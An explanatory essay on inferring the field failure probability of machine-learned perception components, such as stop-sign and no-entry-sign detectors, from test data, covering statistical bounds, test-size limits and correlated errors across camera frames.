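# Inferring the field reliability of a machine-learned component from training and test data

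## What does it mean to say that a learned component is reliable?

A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The term covers the trained model, the code that prepares its inputs (pre-processing) and the code that turns its raw outputs into something the rest of the system can use (post-processing). Carmakers use learned components to detect pedestrians and to read road signs. A mistake in these tasks can kill somebody, so carmakers have to state how often the component will fail in use, preferably before the car is on sale. Their evidence is mostly the examples they used to train and test the component.

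Software engineers define reliability as the probability that software runs without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. This is the American National Standards Institute's definition, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adopts. Most of the work in applying it is specifying what counts as a "failure" and what the "environment" is.

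*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a stop-sign detector. A camera photographs the road ahead, a neural network reports whether the image contains a stop sign, and the car relies on that report to stop at the intersection. The developers start with images that a person has labelled with the right answer and split them into three sets. They use the training data to fit the model's internal parameters, and the tuning data to choose between candidate models and set values such as the detection threshold. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it to estimate the failure probability.

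Nobody who trains a network to recognize stop signs writes down what a stop sign looks like in pixels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that the data are therefore the specification, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image. An engineer cannot check the network against its requirements line by line, so he or she has to rely mostly on testing.

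### Failures and mere errors

A failure is an output that violates the component's safety requirement. In the example of Kläs and colleagues, the detector fails if there is a stop sign, the output is "no stop sign", and no warning of doubt accompanies it. A miss that comes with a warning is still a wrong output, but the car can slow down, so it is no failure. Neither, under this requirement, is a phantom stop sign on an empty road. (A car that brakes hard for phantoms may get rammed from behind. If that matters, it needs a requirement of its own.)

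Errors can be far more common than failures. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each perception error in two driving datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the chosen thresholds for a critical error, though these percentages depend on the thresholds. Standard detection scores count a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul and colleagues offer their measures for screening errors and do not claim that they replace tests of the whole driving system.

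So a better score need not mean a safer detector, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that gains on conventional benchmarks may not appear under safety-oriented criteria. Suppose detector A makes 1,000 errors on a test, of which 950 are phantoms and 50 are unflagged misses, while detector B makes 500, of which 300 are phantoms and 200 are unflagged misses. B is more accurate, but its unflagged misses make it fail four times as often as A.

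### Demands, profiles and rates

A demand is one occasion on which the component must act correctly, here one approach to a stop sign. (A real approach produces many camera frames, but for now one image stands for one approach.) The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which the system has to work, for instance public streets in Germany. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs or demands that the component meets in use. Zhao (2026) notes in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a reliability claim for autonomous vehicles needs the probabilities of the possible scenarios as well as a list of them. For example, "streets in Germany, including in snow" describes a domain, while the proportion of approaches that happen in snow is part of the profile.

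The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the component fails on a randomly chosen demand from real use. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per kilometre. Which measure fits depends on whether the component acts only when called on or all the time. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example of each. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor acts only when something goes wrong, and had a requirement of 10⁻³ failures per demand. Aircraft flight control acts all the time, and may have to meet 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Both measures can be used for the stop-sign detector. If it fails on 0.002 of approaches and the car meets five stop signs an hour, its failure rate is 0.01 per hour, or an average of one unflagged miss in 100 hours of driving. Phantom signs can turn up on any stretch of road,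 with no demand to count them against, so they are better measured per hour or per kilometre.

Kläs and colleagues set their detector a target failure probability of 0.002 and require a confidence level of 99.99%, two numbers that people often confuse. The target applies to the detector, while the confidence level applies to the procedure that computes an upper bound on the failure probability from test results. If a team repeated the procedure many times with fresh test samples, the bound would be correct at least 9,999 times in 10,000. Requiring this much confidence makes the test stricter. A detector that failed on exactly 0.002 of inputs would miss about 200 signs in 100,000 test images, yet Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149 misses, because a detector at the limit would miss so few less than once in 10,000 tests.

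### The failure probability as a weighted sum

Write Pr(x) for the probability of input x under the operational profile, and let 1_f(x) be 1 if the model f fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

$$p = \sum_{x} 1_f(x)\,\Pr(x).$$

In words: go through every possible input, keep those on which the model fails, and add up their probabilities. With invented numbers and a world of only five images, the sum looks like this:

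| Image | Model's output | Pr(x), southern town | Pr(x), mountain town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign, daylight | correct | 0.9000 | 0.8500 |
| Clean sign, night | correct | 0.0800 | 0.1000 |
| Clean sign, rain | correct | 0.0185 | 0.0290 |
| Sign half behind a branch | failure | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Sign under snow | failure | 0.0005 | 0.0200 |
| **Failure probability** | | **0.0015** | **0.0210** |

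The same model meets the 0.002 target in the south and misses it by a factor of ten in the mountains. This is why Littlewood insists that the reliability of a software product means its reliability in a particular environment. The number of inputs on which a model fails is of little use by itself, because reliability depends on how often those inputs come up.

Machine-learning researchers know this sum under another name. The generalization error of a model is its expected error on new inputs from the distribution that produced its data. To compute it one needs a loss function, which scores each output against the correct answer y, and the simplest is the zero-one loss: 1 for a wrong output, 0 for a right one. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, who studies a detector for no-entry signs at airports, proves that for a model that sorts inputs into two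 classes the generalization error under this loss is exactly the failure probability. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \sum_{x,y} 1_f(x)\Pr(x,y) = \sum_x 1_f(x)\sum_y \Pr(x,y) = \sum_x 1_f(x)\Pr(x) = p.$$

The first step writes the expected loss as a weighted sum over all pairs of image and label. The second moves 1_f(x) out of the inner sum, which is valid because each image has one correct answer, so whether the model is wrong depends only on the image. The third adds up the probabilities of an image with each of its possible labels to get the probability of the image. For inputs that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define their "probability of misclassification per random input" this way, extending the probability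 of failure on demand to classifiers.

If generalization error is the probability of failure, learning theory seems to answer a safety question. Learning theorists have proved many upper bounds on generalization error, and each would also limit how often the detector fails on the road.

This result depends on two conditions. The first is that every incorrect response counts as a failure, as Pai assumes. That is harmless in the airport study, which considers only scenes with a sign, where the only possible mistake is a miss. For a detector that also produces phantoms, the ordinary zero-one loss counts harmless and dangerous errors alike, so one has to replace it with a loss that is 1 only for failures. The second condition is that the distribution that produced the data matches the operational profile. This is easier to overlook because the proof uses one symbol, Pr, for both, although generalization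 error refers to the data distribution and failure probability refers to the operational profile. If the developers collected their images in the southern town, the theorem applies to the failure probability there, which is 0.0015, while the failure probability for drivers in the mountains is still 0.0210.

### Can deterministic software have a failure probability?

Some safety engineers reject the idea of assigning a failure probability to software. Unlike a brake disc, which wears out at an unpredictable time, a program always returns the same output, right or wrong, for the same input and state. Engineers call a program's failures systematic, and many standards therefore set no probabilistic targets for software. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the aviation guidance DO-178C, under which developing software to a given level "does not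 imply the assignment of a failure rate".

Daniels and Tudor object to the model behind most statistical testing, the Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure each time. A program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs, for example, works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. A program that cannot handle 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020 and crashed the next day. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) extends the objection to machine learning and also argues that measuring safety through random failures does nothing to uncover the design faults that cause systematic ones.

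Littlewood's reply, which predates these papers, is that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, not when failures happen in use. Their timing is uncertain because nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, similarly argues that failure is certain once circumstances activate the fault, but that those circumstances have a probability. The detector in the table fails every time the sign is under snow, so the uncertainty about when it will fail this way is the uncertainty about when it will encounter that condition.

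That seems right, but it holds only under the conditions that Ladkin (2022) sets out in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, in answer to Daniels and Tudor. Each trial must be well defined, with a beginning, an end and a yes-or-no outcome. The software must start each trial in the same state, so that earlier trials cannot influence later ones, and the chance of failure must stay constant. The result also applies only to the operational profile used in testing. The overflowing counter violates the condition on the starting state. The leap-day program violates the condition on the profile, because the date is one of its inputs and nobody has tested it on future dates. Ladkin admits that inputs can be hard to spot. When a team jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea, a ship's radar stopped working, although its manufacturer believed that the radar did not use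 them.

The stop-sign detector does rather well under the rule about state. Daniels and Tudor grant that the Bernoulli model might suit software that stores nothing between runs, and Pai points out that a feedforward network, one without internal loops, fits this description because its output after training depends only on the current image. Post-processing that carries information from frame to frame does store something, so a trial should cover a whole approach and begin with a reset. The detector does less well on the profile, where a new sign design or a first winter in the mountains would pose the same problem as 29 February.

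Khlaaf's complaint still holds despite the reply, because a failure probability does not explain why a component fails. But finding faults is a different task from estimating how often they cause failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) observes that a counterexample shows that failure is possible, but not whether the failure rate meets a required bound. In Zhao's example, removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

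Rushby gives a more practical reason for the standards' silence. Nobody can measure rates like 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing, so the standards aim to make software correct instead. That approach is mostly unavailable for large neural networks because, according to the National Academies, formal proof methods do not scale to them. Kläs and colleagues conclude that probabilistic targets make particular sense for learned components, since some systematic faults will very likely remain and engineers have techniques for estimating how often inputs will trigger them.

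### From test data to a claim about the field

Suppose, then, that the detector has missed 100 of 100,000 test signs, and its makers want to claim that it will fail on fewer than two in every 1,000 approaches on German streets. Between the count and the claim stands a chain of assumptions:

1. **Enough tests:** the test set is so large that luck is an implausible explanation for the low number of failures.
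2. **Independent tests:** the developers drew each test image separately from one fixed distribution, so that no image tells anything about another, as neighbouring frames of the same sign would.
3. **An untouched test set:** nobody used the test images, or the scores on them, to train, tune or choose the model.
4. **Field inputs like the test inputs:** cars in use meet the same kinds of sign, weather and road as the test set contains, and equally often.
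5. **Correct labels:** the label on each image matches what stood at the roadside, since a real sign with the label "no sign" turns a miss into an apparent success.

More images of the same kind strengthen only the first link. Zhao warns that extra images do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative profile, a biased judge of the outputs or a false assumption of independence. A million images from the southern town would give the makers a very precise figure, but only for that town.

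## How many independent tests show a low failure rate?

Of the five links in that chain, only the size of the test is a matter of pure arithmetic. The arithmetic takes the other four for granted, above all that each test is an independent draw from the operational profile. (Consecutive video frames are not, so a recording of 100,000 frames is worth far fewer than 100,000 tests.)

### A test without failures

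Suppose a team wants to show that its stop-sign detector fails on fewer than 1 in 100 approaches, and the detector is tested on n independent approaches and never fails. If its failure probability is p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, the probability of passing 100 out of 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37, so that result is only weak evidence that p is below 0.01. The probability of passing 299 out of 299 is 0.0495. A detector that fails on 1% of approaches or more would therefore pass all 299 tests less than 5% of the time, so a team that accepts only detectors that pass all 299 can claim a failure probability below 0.01 with 95% confidence.

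For the general rule, write δ for the chance of a wrong bound that the team will tolerate, which is 0.05 at 95% confidence. The team needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost −p. Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, the team needs about 3/p clean tests, and n clean tests show at 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

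The same numbers apply to failures per hour. A component that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so the team needs about 3/λ hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most λ.

The last two columns of the table below convert the number of tests needed for 95% confidence into time. The driving column is for one car, assumed to drive an hour a day and meet five stop signs an hour, or 1,825 a year. In the flying column, p is a failure rate per hour, and the time is for one aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, a figure Rushby uses.

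| Target p | Clean tests, 95% | Clean tests, 99% | One car | One aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 2 months | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 1.6 years | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 16 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 461,000 | 160 years | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 1,600 years | 1,000 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 16,000 years | 10,000 years |
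| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 160,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1.6 million years | 1 million years |

A target failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The failure rate in the last row comes from aviation. Under US guidance, a catastrophic failure condition should be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of an aircraft type. Rushby shows how this leads to 10⁻⁹. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10⁷ hours in total. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, the rate allowed for each way is about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The test would take three billion hours, about 300 times as many as the fleet will fly before it retires.

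Even much less strict targets can be impossible to demonstrate if independent data are scarce. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, use the zero-failure bound to calculate the minimum amount of data needed to test a car detector based on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Their targets limit the average share of false detections per frame. The bound still gives a minimum for such an average because the best possible result is zero errors in every frame. When they counted each continuous recording as one independent unit, neither KITTI nor nuScenes, two public driving datasets, had enough recordings for any of their targets.

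Proving a program correct on most inputs reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a mathematical proof covers every input except a region that makes up a share w of use, and the program fails on a fraction q of the inputs in that region. The overall failure probability is then wq. If w = 0.001, showing that q < 10⁻⁶ is enough to show an overall failure probability below 10⁻⁹. This takes three million runs without a failure inside the region, instead of three billion over all inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* derives this reduction, a factor of 1/w, for ordinary programs. Large neural networks benefit less because formal proof methods do not scale to them.

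### When some tests fail

A single failure does not sink the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. Suppose a team has seen k failures in n tests. The exact binomial bound, which statisticians also call the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the failure probability p_U that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if the failure probability were p_U. Each term is the chance of exactly i failures, and its binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which i of the n tests fail. If the failure probability were above p_U, the chance of k or fewer failures would be below δ, so the team rules out those values. When k = 0, only the term (1 − p_U)ⁿ remains, which gives the zero-failure bound.

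For a target of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the formula requires 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one and 628 with two. For small p, these numbers approach fixed multiples of 1/p. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the multiples as 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one and 6.30 for two.

The detector that missed 100 of 100,000 signs has a measured failure probability of 0.001. The exact upper bound is 0.0012 at 95% confidence and 0.0014 at 99.99%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for its beating the 0.002 target.

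The team has to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose it plans 299 tests with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and then adds 174 more tests to qualify under the one-failure rule. A detector with a failure probability of exactly 0.01 passes at the first stage 4.95% of the time and at the second stage another 2.6%, for a total of about 7.6%. The team therefore has 92.4% confidence, not the 95% it reports. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* avoids this problem by using "anytime-valid" bounds, which hold no matter when the tester stops. These bounds are somewhat wider, which changes the constants but not how the number of tests grows as the target failure rate falls.

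### The chance that a good component fails the test

The calculations so far protect the people who rely on the detector, but the team that built it also risks having a good detector rejected by chance. If 3/p clean tests are required, a detector whose true failure probability is a tenth of the target passes with probability e^(−0.3), or 74%. A detector at half the target passes with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%, so it will usually be rejected even though it is better than required.

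The remedy is a longer test that tolerates some failures. The next table shows NIST's multiples alongside the chance of passing. In every row, a detector exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Passes at a tenth of the target | Passes at half the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 92% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.30/p | 97% | 39% |
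| 5 | 10.51/p | 99.9% | 57% |
| 10 | 16.96/p | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 20 | 29.06/p | over 99.9% | 94% |

NIST advises raising the number of allowed failures until the test becomes unacceptably long, because short tests are unfair to the supplier. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes a true failure probability of about half the target, and limits both the chance of rejecting such a system and the chance of accepting a bad one. According to the table, keeping both chances near 5% takes about 30/p tests, ten times the 3/p given by the rule of three. I would treat 3/p as the minimum and 30/p as a realistic number for a team without a large safety margin.

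The stop-sign detector of Kläs and colleagues shows the same trade-off between the length of a test and the chance that a good detector passes it. For a target failure probability of 0.002 at 99.99% confidence, 4,601 tests without a failure would be enough. A detector with a true failure probability of 0.001 would pass that test only 1% of the time, but it would almost always pass the longer test, which requires fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images.

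### Hoeffding's inequality and the price of precision

Learning theorists often start from a different question: how far can the measured error be from the true error? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If R is the true expected loss, R̂ the average loss on n independent samples and ε a tolerance, then

$$\Pr\big(|R-\hat R|>\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

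samples keep the chance of a larger gap below δ.

Pai applies this to the detector for no-entry signs at airports. The network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images, and Pai requires a measured miss rate of at most 10%. Pai sets the tolerance to half the difference, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. The formula gives ln(2,000)/(2 × 0.012²), which rounds up to 26,393 independent samples. Halving the tolerance to 0.006 would increase this to about 105,600.

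The measured failure rate varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of tests. Because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, halving the tolerance requires four times as many tests.

Hoeffding's formula also requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare, because it does not use the fact that p is small and allows for the largest possible scatter, which occurs at p = 0.5. Pai calls the resulting sample size a pessimistic worst case and suggests a normal approximation as one alternative. At a miss rate of 10%, that would reduce the 26,393 samples to about 6,800. The excess grows as failures get rarer. To show p < 0.001 at 95% confidence from a test with no failures, the one-sided form of the inequality requires ln(20)/(2 × 0.001²), or about 1.5 million tests, while the zero-failure bound requires 2,995.

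(Hoeffding proved a sharper version too, and Patel and Jung use it as part of their test. When every loss is zero, it gives exactly (1 − p)ⁿ, so the waste disappears.)

The number of tests needed to estimate a failure probability p grows with the square of the precision, but this is consistent with the figure of 3/p tests when the precision is relative to p. For a rare failure, the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives a confidence interval with a half-width of about d = z√(p/n), where n is the number of tests and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so n = z²p/d². If d only has to be a fixed fraction of p, one factor of p cancels and n grows as 1/p. This is a reasonable requirement because nobody needs to know a failure probability of one in a million to within one in a billion. For example, measuring p to within 20% either way takes about 96/p tests, enough to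 see roughly 100 failures.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that controls aircraft. They required a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the first table. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

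Waiting for one failure is not enough, because a rule that rejects only 5% of good systems would still accept a system that fails ten times as often more than half the time. Reducing that chance to about 1% requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies under test.

Butler and Finelli examine two ways engineers have tried to get around this. A reliability growth model extrapolates from the failures that testers have found and repaired. In one experiment they cite, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

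The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the program separately and the majority output is used. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 in 10¹² inputs. At one input a second, that makes about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Without independence, the hourly figure could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². In an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, Knight and Leveson found far more joint failures than independence predicts. A feasible test also cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. If joint failures happen once in 10⁷ hours, a test of 100 years will most likely see none, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

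Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. Take an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. In their model, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

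When t = t₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. To give the same odds for 10⁹ hours, the observer must first see 10⁹ hours without a failure.

A justified prior belief in a system's reliability can reduce the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that anyone has grounds for a strong enough one. In their example, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, after a 1,000-hour test without failure, must already have believed in almost those odds before the test. The track record of a development method does not help much. If a method has produced a good enough system n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system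 still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short.

They also explain why finding and fixing bugs gives diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was about 70 times the estimate. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. This is a particular problem for learned components, because retraining on a few missed signs can change the network's output on any other image.

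I find the core of both arguments hard to dispute because it does not depend on the details of a statistical model. Littlewood and Strigini observe that classical and Bayesian methods generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong, while the evidence falls short by several factors of ten.

### How low can testing go?

Rushby puts the practical limit at about 10⁻⁴, provided that test cases occur with exactly the same probabilities as in real operation. This limit is plausible because the test takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, as the first table shows. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. According to Daniels and Tudor, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate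 ultra-high reliability.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their message after two decades, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the confidence required and how much testing someone can pay for. A nuclear protection system with a few lines of code, for example, is very different from an air traffic control system.

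They also acknowledged that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. Butler and Finelli had already noted that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet their aircraft requirement if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

The stop-sign detector is one of these slow systems. It faces only a few demands an hour, but a computer can check an image in a fraction of a second. At a tenth of a second per image, three billion images would take one computer 9.5 years and a thousand computers three and a half days. So the old objection about running time mostly doesn't apply to this kind of component. The difficulty is the data, because somebody would have to collect three billion independent approaches and label them. At ten seconds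 per label, the labeling alone would take more than eight million hours.

Software could supply the labels, and a simulator would have a record of where it placed each sign. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that the doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the oracle, the mechanism that judges each output right or wrong, can be trusted. If an automatic labeller misses the same snow-covered signs as the detector, the test counts those misses as successes.

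## How do errors on single images become failures in operation?

The calculations so far treat each approach to a sign as a single image. In practice, a camera takes many images on the way to an intersection, and the car may also carry LiDAR and radar. Missing the sign in one image out of a dozen is usually harmless, because the system fails on a demand only if enough of its camera images and other sensor readings fail together.

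If twelve images of a sign together give excellent recognition even though accuracy on each image is mediocre, a team only has to demonstrate the mediocre accuracy, which takes far fewer tests. But this argument depends on whether the misses are spread over all the signs or concentrated on a few, which a per-image score does not measure.

### Twelve looks at one sign

Pai's airport detector belongs to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A camera films the way ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a no-entry sign. Post-processing confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, consecutive or not. The component therefore fails on a real sign if the network misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images.

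The figure of 12 images depends on how quickly the system has to warn the pilot. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three seconds of reaction time and another 20 while braking. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, so the 12 images are only about a tenth of a second apart.

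The target comes from aviation rules, which allow one minor failure condition per 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram that divides such an allowance among the parts of a system, leaves 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to a target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

If the network misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of missing the sign is

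$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{m=7}^{12}\binom{12}{m}p^m(1-p)^{12-m}.$$

For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7 in 100,000, and the other five bring the total to 5.0 in 100,000. The sum reaches the target at p = 0.124, which is where the limit of 12.4% in the previous section comes from. Pai requires 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that gets every tenth image wrong would thus miss only one sign in 20,000. (Requiring fewer than 6 detections would tolerate an even worse network, but it would also confirm more phantom signs, which Pai leaves to future work.)

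### When the misses cluster

Two networks can both miss 10% of images in different ways. The first has a 10% chance of missing any image of any sign. The second detects nine signs out of ten in every image and the tenth in none, perhaps because snow covers it. They get the same score on a test set of single images, but the first misses 5 signs in 100,000 and the second misses 10,000.

Real networks presumably fall somewhere in between. One way to model them is to give each sign its own miss probability q, which is the same for all 12 images but varies between signs, with an average of 0.1. Taking more images then helps with easy signs but does little for hard ones. The component misses a sign with q = 0.3 in only 4% of approaches, but it misses one with q = 0.7 in 88%.

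If q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the number of misses per sign follows a beta-binomial distribution. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, use this distribution for errors that several sensors share. Its two parameters depend on the average miss rate p and on ρ, the correlation between misses on any two images of the same sign:

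$$\theta_1=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\qquad \theta_2=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

After the component misses a sign in one image, its chance of missing that sign in another given image is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this chance rises from 10% to 19%.

Neither paper applies this distribution to the airport detector, so here are the steps. With p and ρ both at 0.1, θ₁ is 0.9 and θ₂ is 8.1. The probability of exactly 7 misses is

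$$792\times\frac{(0.9\times1.9\times\cdots\times6.9)\,(8.1\times9.1\times\cdots\times12.1)}{9\times10\times\cdots\times20}=0.0051.$$

The first bracket has one factor for each miss and the second has one for each detection. For 8 misses, the binomial coefficient becomes 495, the first bracket gains the factor 7.9 and the second loses the factor 12.1, which gives a probability of 0.0021. Continuing up to 12 misses and adding the probabilities gives 0.0081, or about 810 missed signs per 100,000. The target is 20 per 100,000. The following table gives the results of the same calculation for other correlations.

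| Correlation between images | Chance of another miss after one miss | Missed signs per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 18 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 810 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 7,300 |
| 1 | 100% | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes nearly all of the margin. At 0.1, the component misses 40 times as many signs as the target allows. To meet the target at that correlation, the network would have to miss fewer than about 0.9% of images, instead of 10%. The first and last rows hold for any curve, but the middle rows are only rough guides because they depend on the beta curve and on the assumption that every pair of images has the same correlation.

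Pai does not measure the correlation. *ERA* (2026) reports one for a different task, in which an agent searches for objects and estimates their distance from camera images. When two camera positions were 0.18 to 0.5 metres apart, the errors in the distance estimates had a correlation of 0.87. Averaging the estimates from two such views removes 3% of the error, compared with 29% if the errors were independent. The 0.87 does not apply to the taxiing aircraft, because the errors there are missed signs and the aircraft moves about 1.5 metres between images. Still, the result gives little reason to expect a correlation as low as 0.01.

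### Does it matter if the model only sets requirements?

Pai admits that the independence assumption fails for video, whose images form a correlated time series. Pai responds that the binomial model is used only to set the requirements, which meet the target "by construction". The team must then verify the component with realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements derived from them represent a tolerable worst case.

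The table contradicts the argument about the worst case. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.1 satisfies the per-image requirement exactly and still misses far too many signs. The construction assumes that misses are independent, so it guarantees the target only when they are. The network's lack of memory does not make them independent, because nearly identical images tend to get the same answer.

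The argument about verification is better. Pai's requirements still include the original one, that the chance of missing a sign be below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, and a team that tests this on whole approaches will notice if misses cluster. But by the zero-failure formula, the team needs 14,978 independent approaches without a missed sign to reach 95% confidence. The limit of 0.1 per image was attractive because it seemed to make such a test unnecessary. The limit is a sensible design goal, but meeting it does not show that the component meets the target per sign.

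Berk and colleagues avoid the independence assumption for successive looks by counting runs of errors. They note that driver assistance systems typically react only to information that persists over several measurement cycles, so the errors that matter are those that last. If λⱼ is the rate of runs of at least j bad cycles, then

$$\lambda_j=\lambda_{j-1}\times\Pr(\text{another bad cycle after } j-1 \text{ in a row}).$$

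Suppose, as an invented example, that errors start 10 times an hour and that each has a 60% chance of continuing into the next cycle. Runs of at least five cycles then occur about 10 × 0.6⁴ = 1.3 times an hour. If we knew only that 25 of the 72,000 cycles in an hour were bad, and assumed that errors were independent, we would expect five in a row about once in three trillion hours. However, long runs are rarer than single errors, so counting runs provides less data.

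### Three sensors and a vote

A second kind of sensor should provide more independent evidence than a second image from the same camera. Low sun can blind a camera, for example, while a radar can still measure distances. Engineers often combine three sensors by majority vote, as with the three separately written programs in the previous section. If each sensor fails independently with probability p, the vote fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is far smaller than p when p is small.

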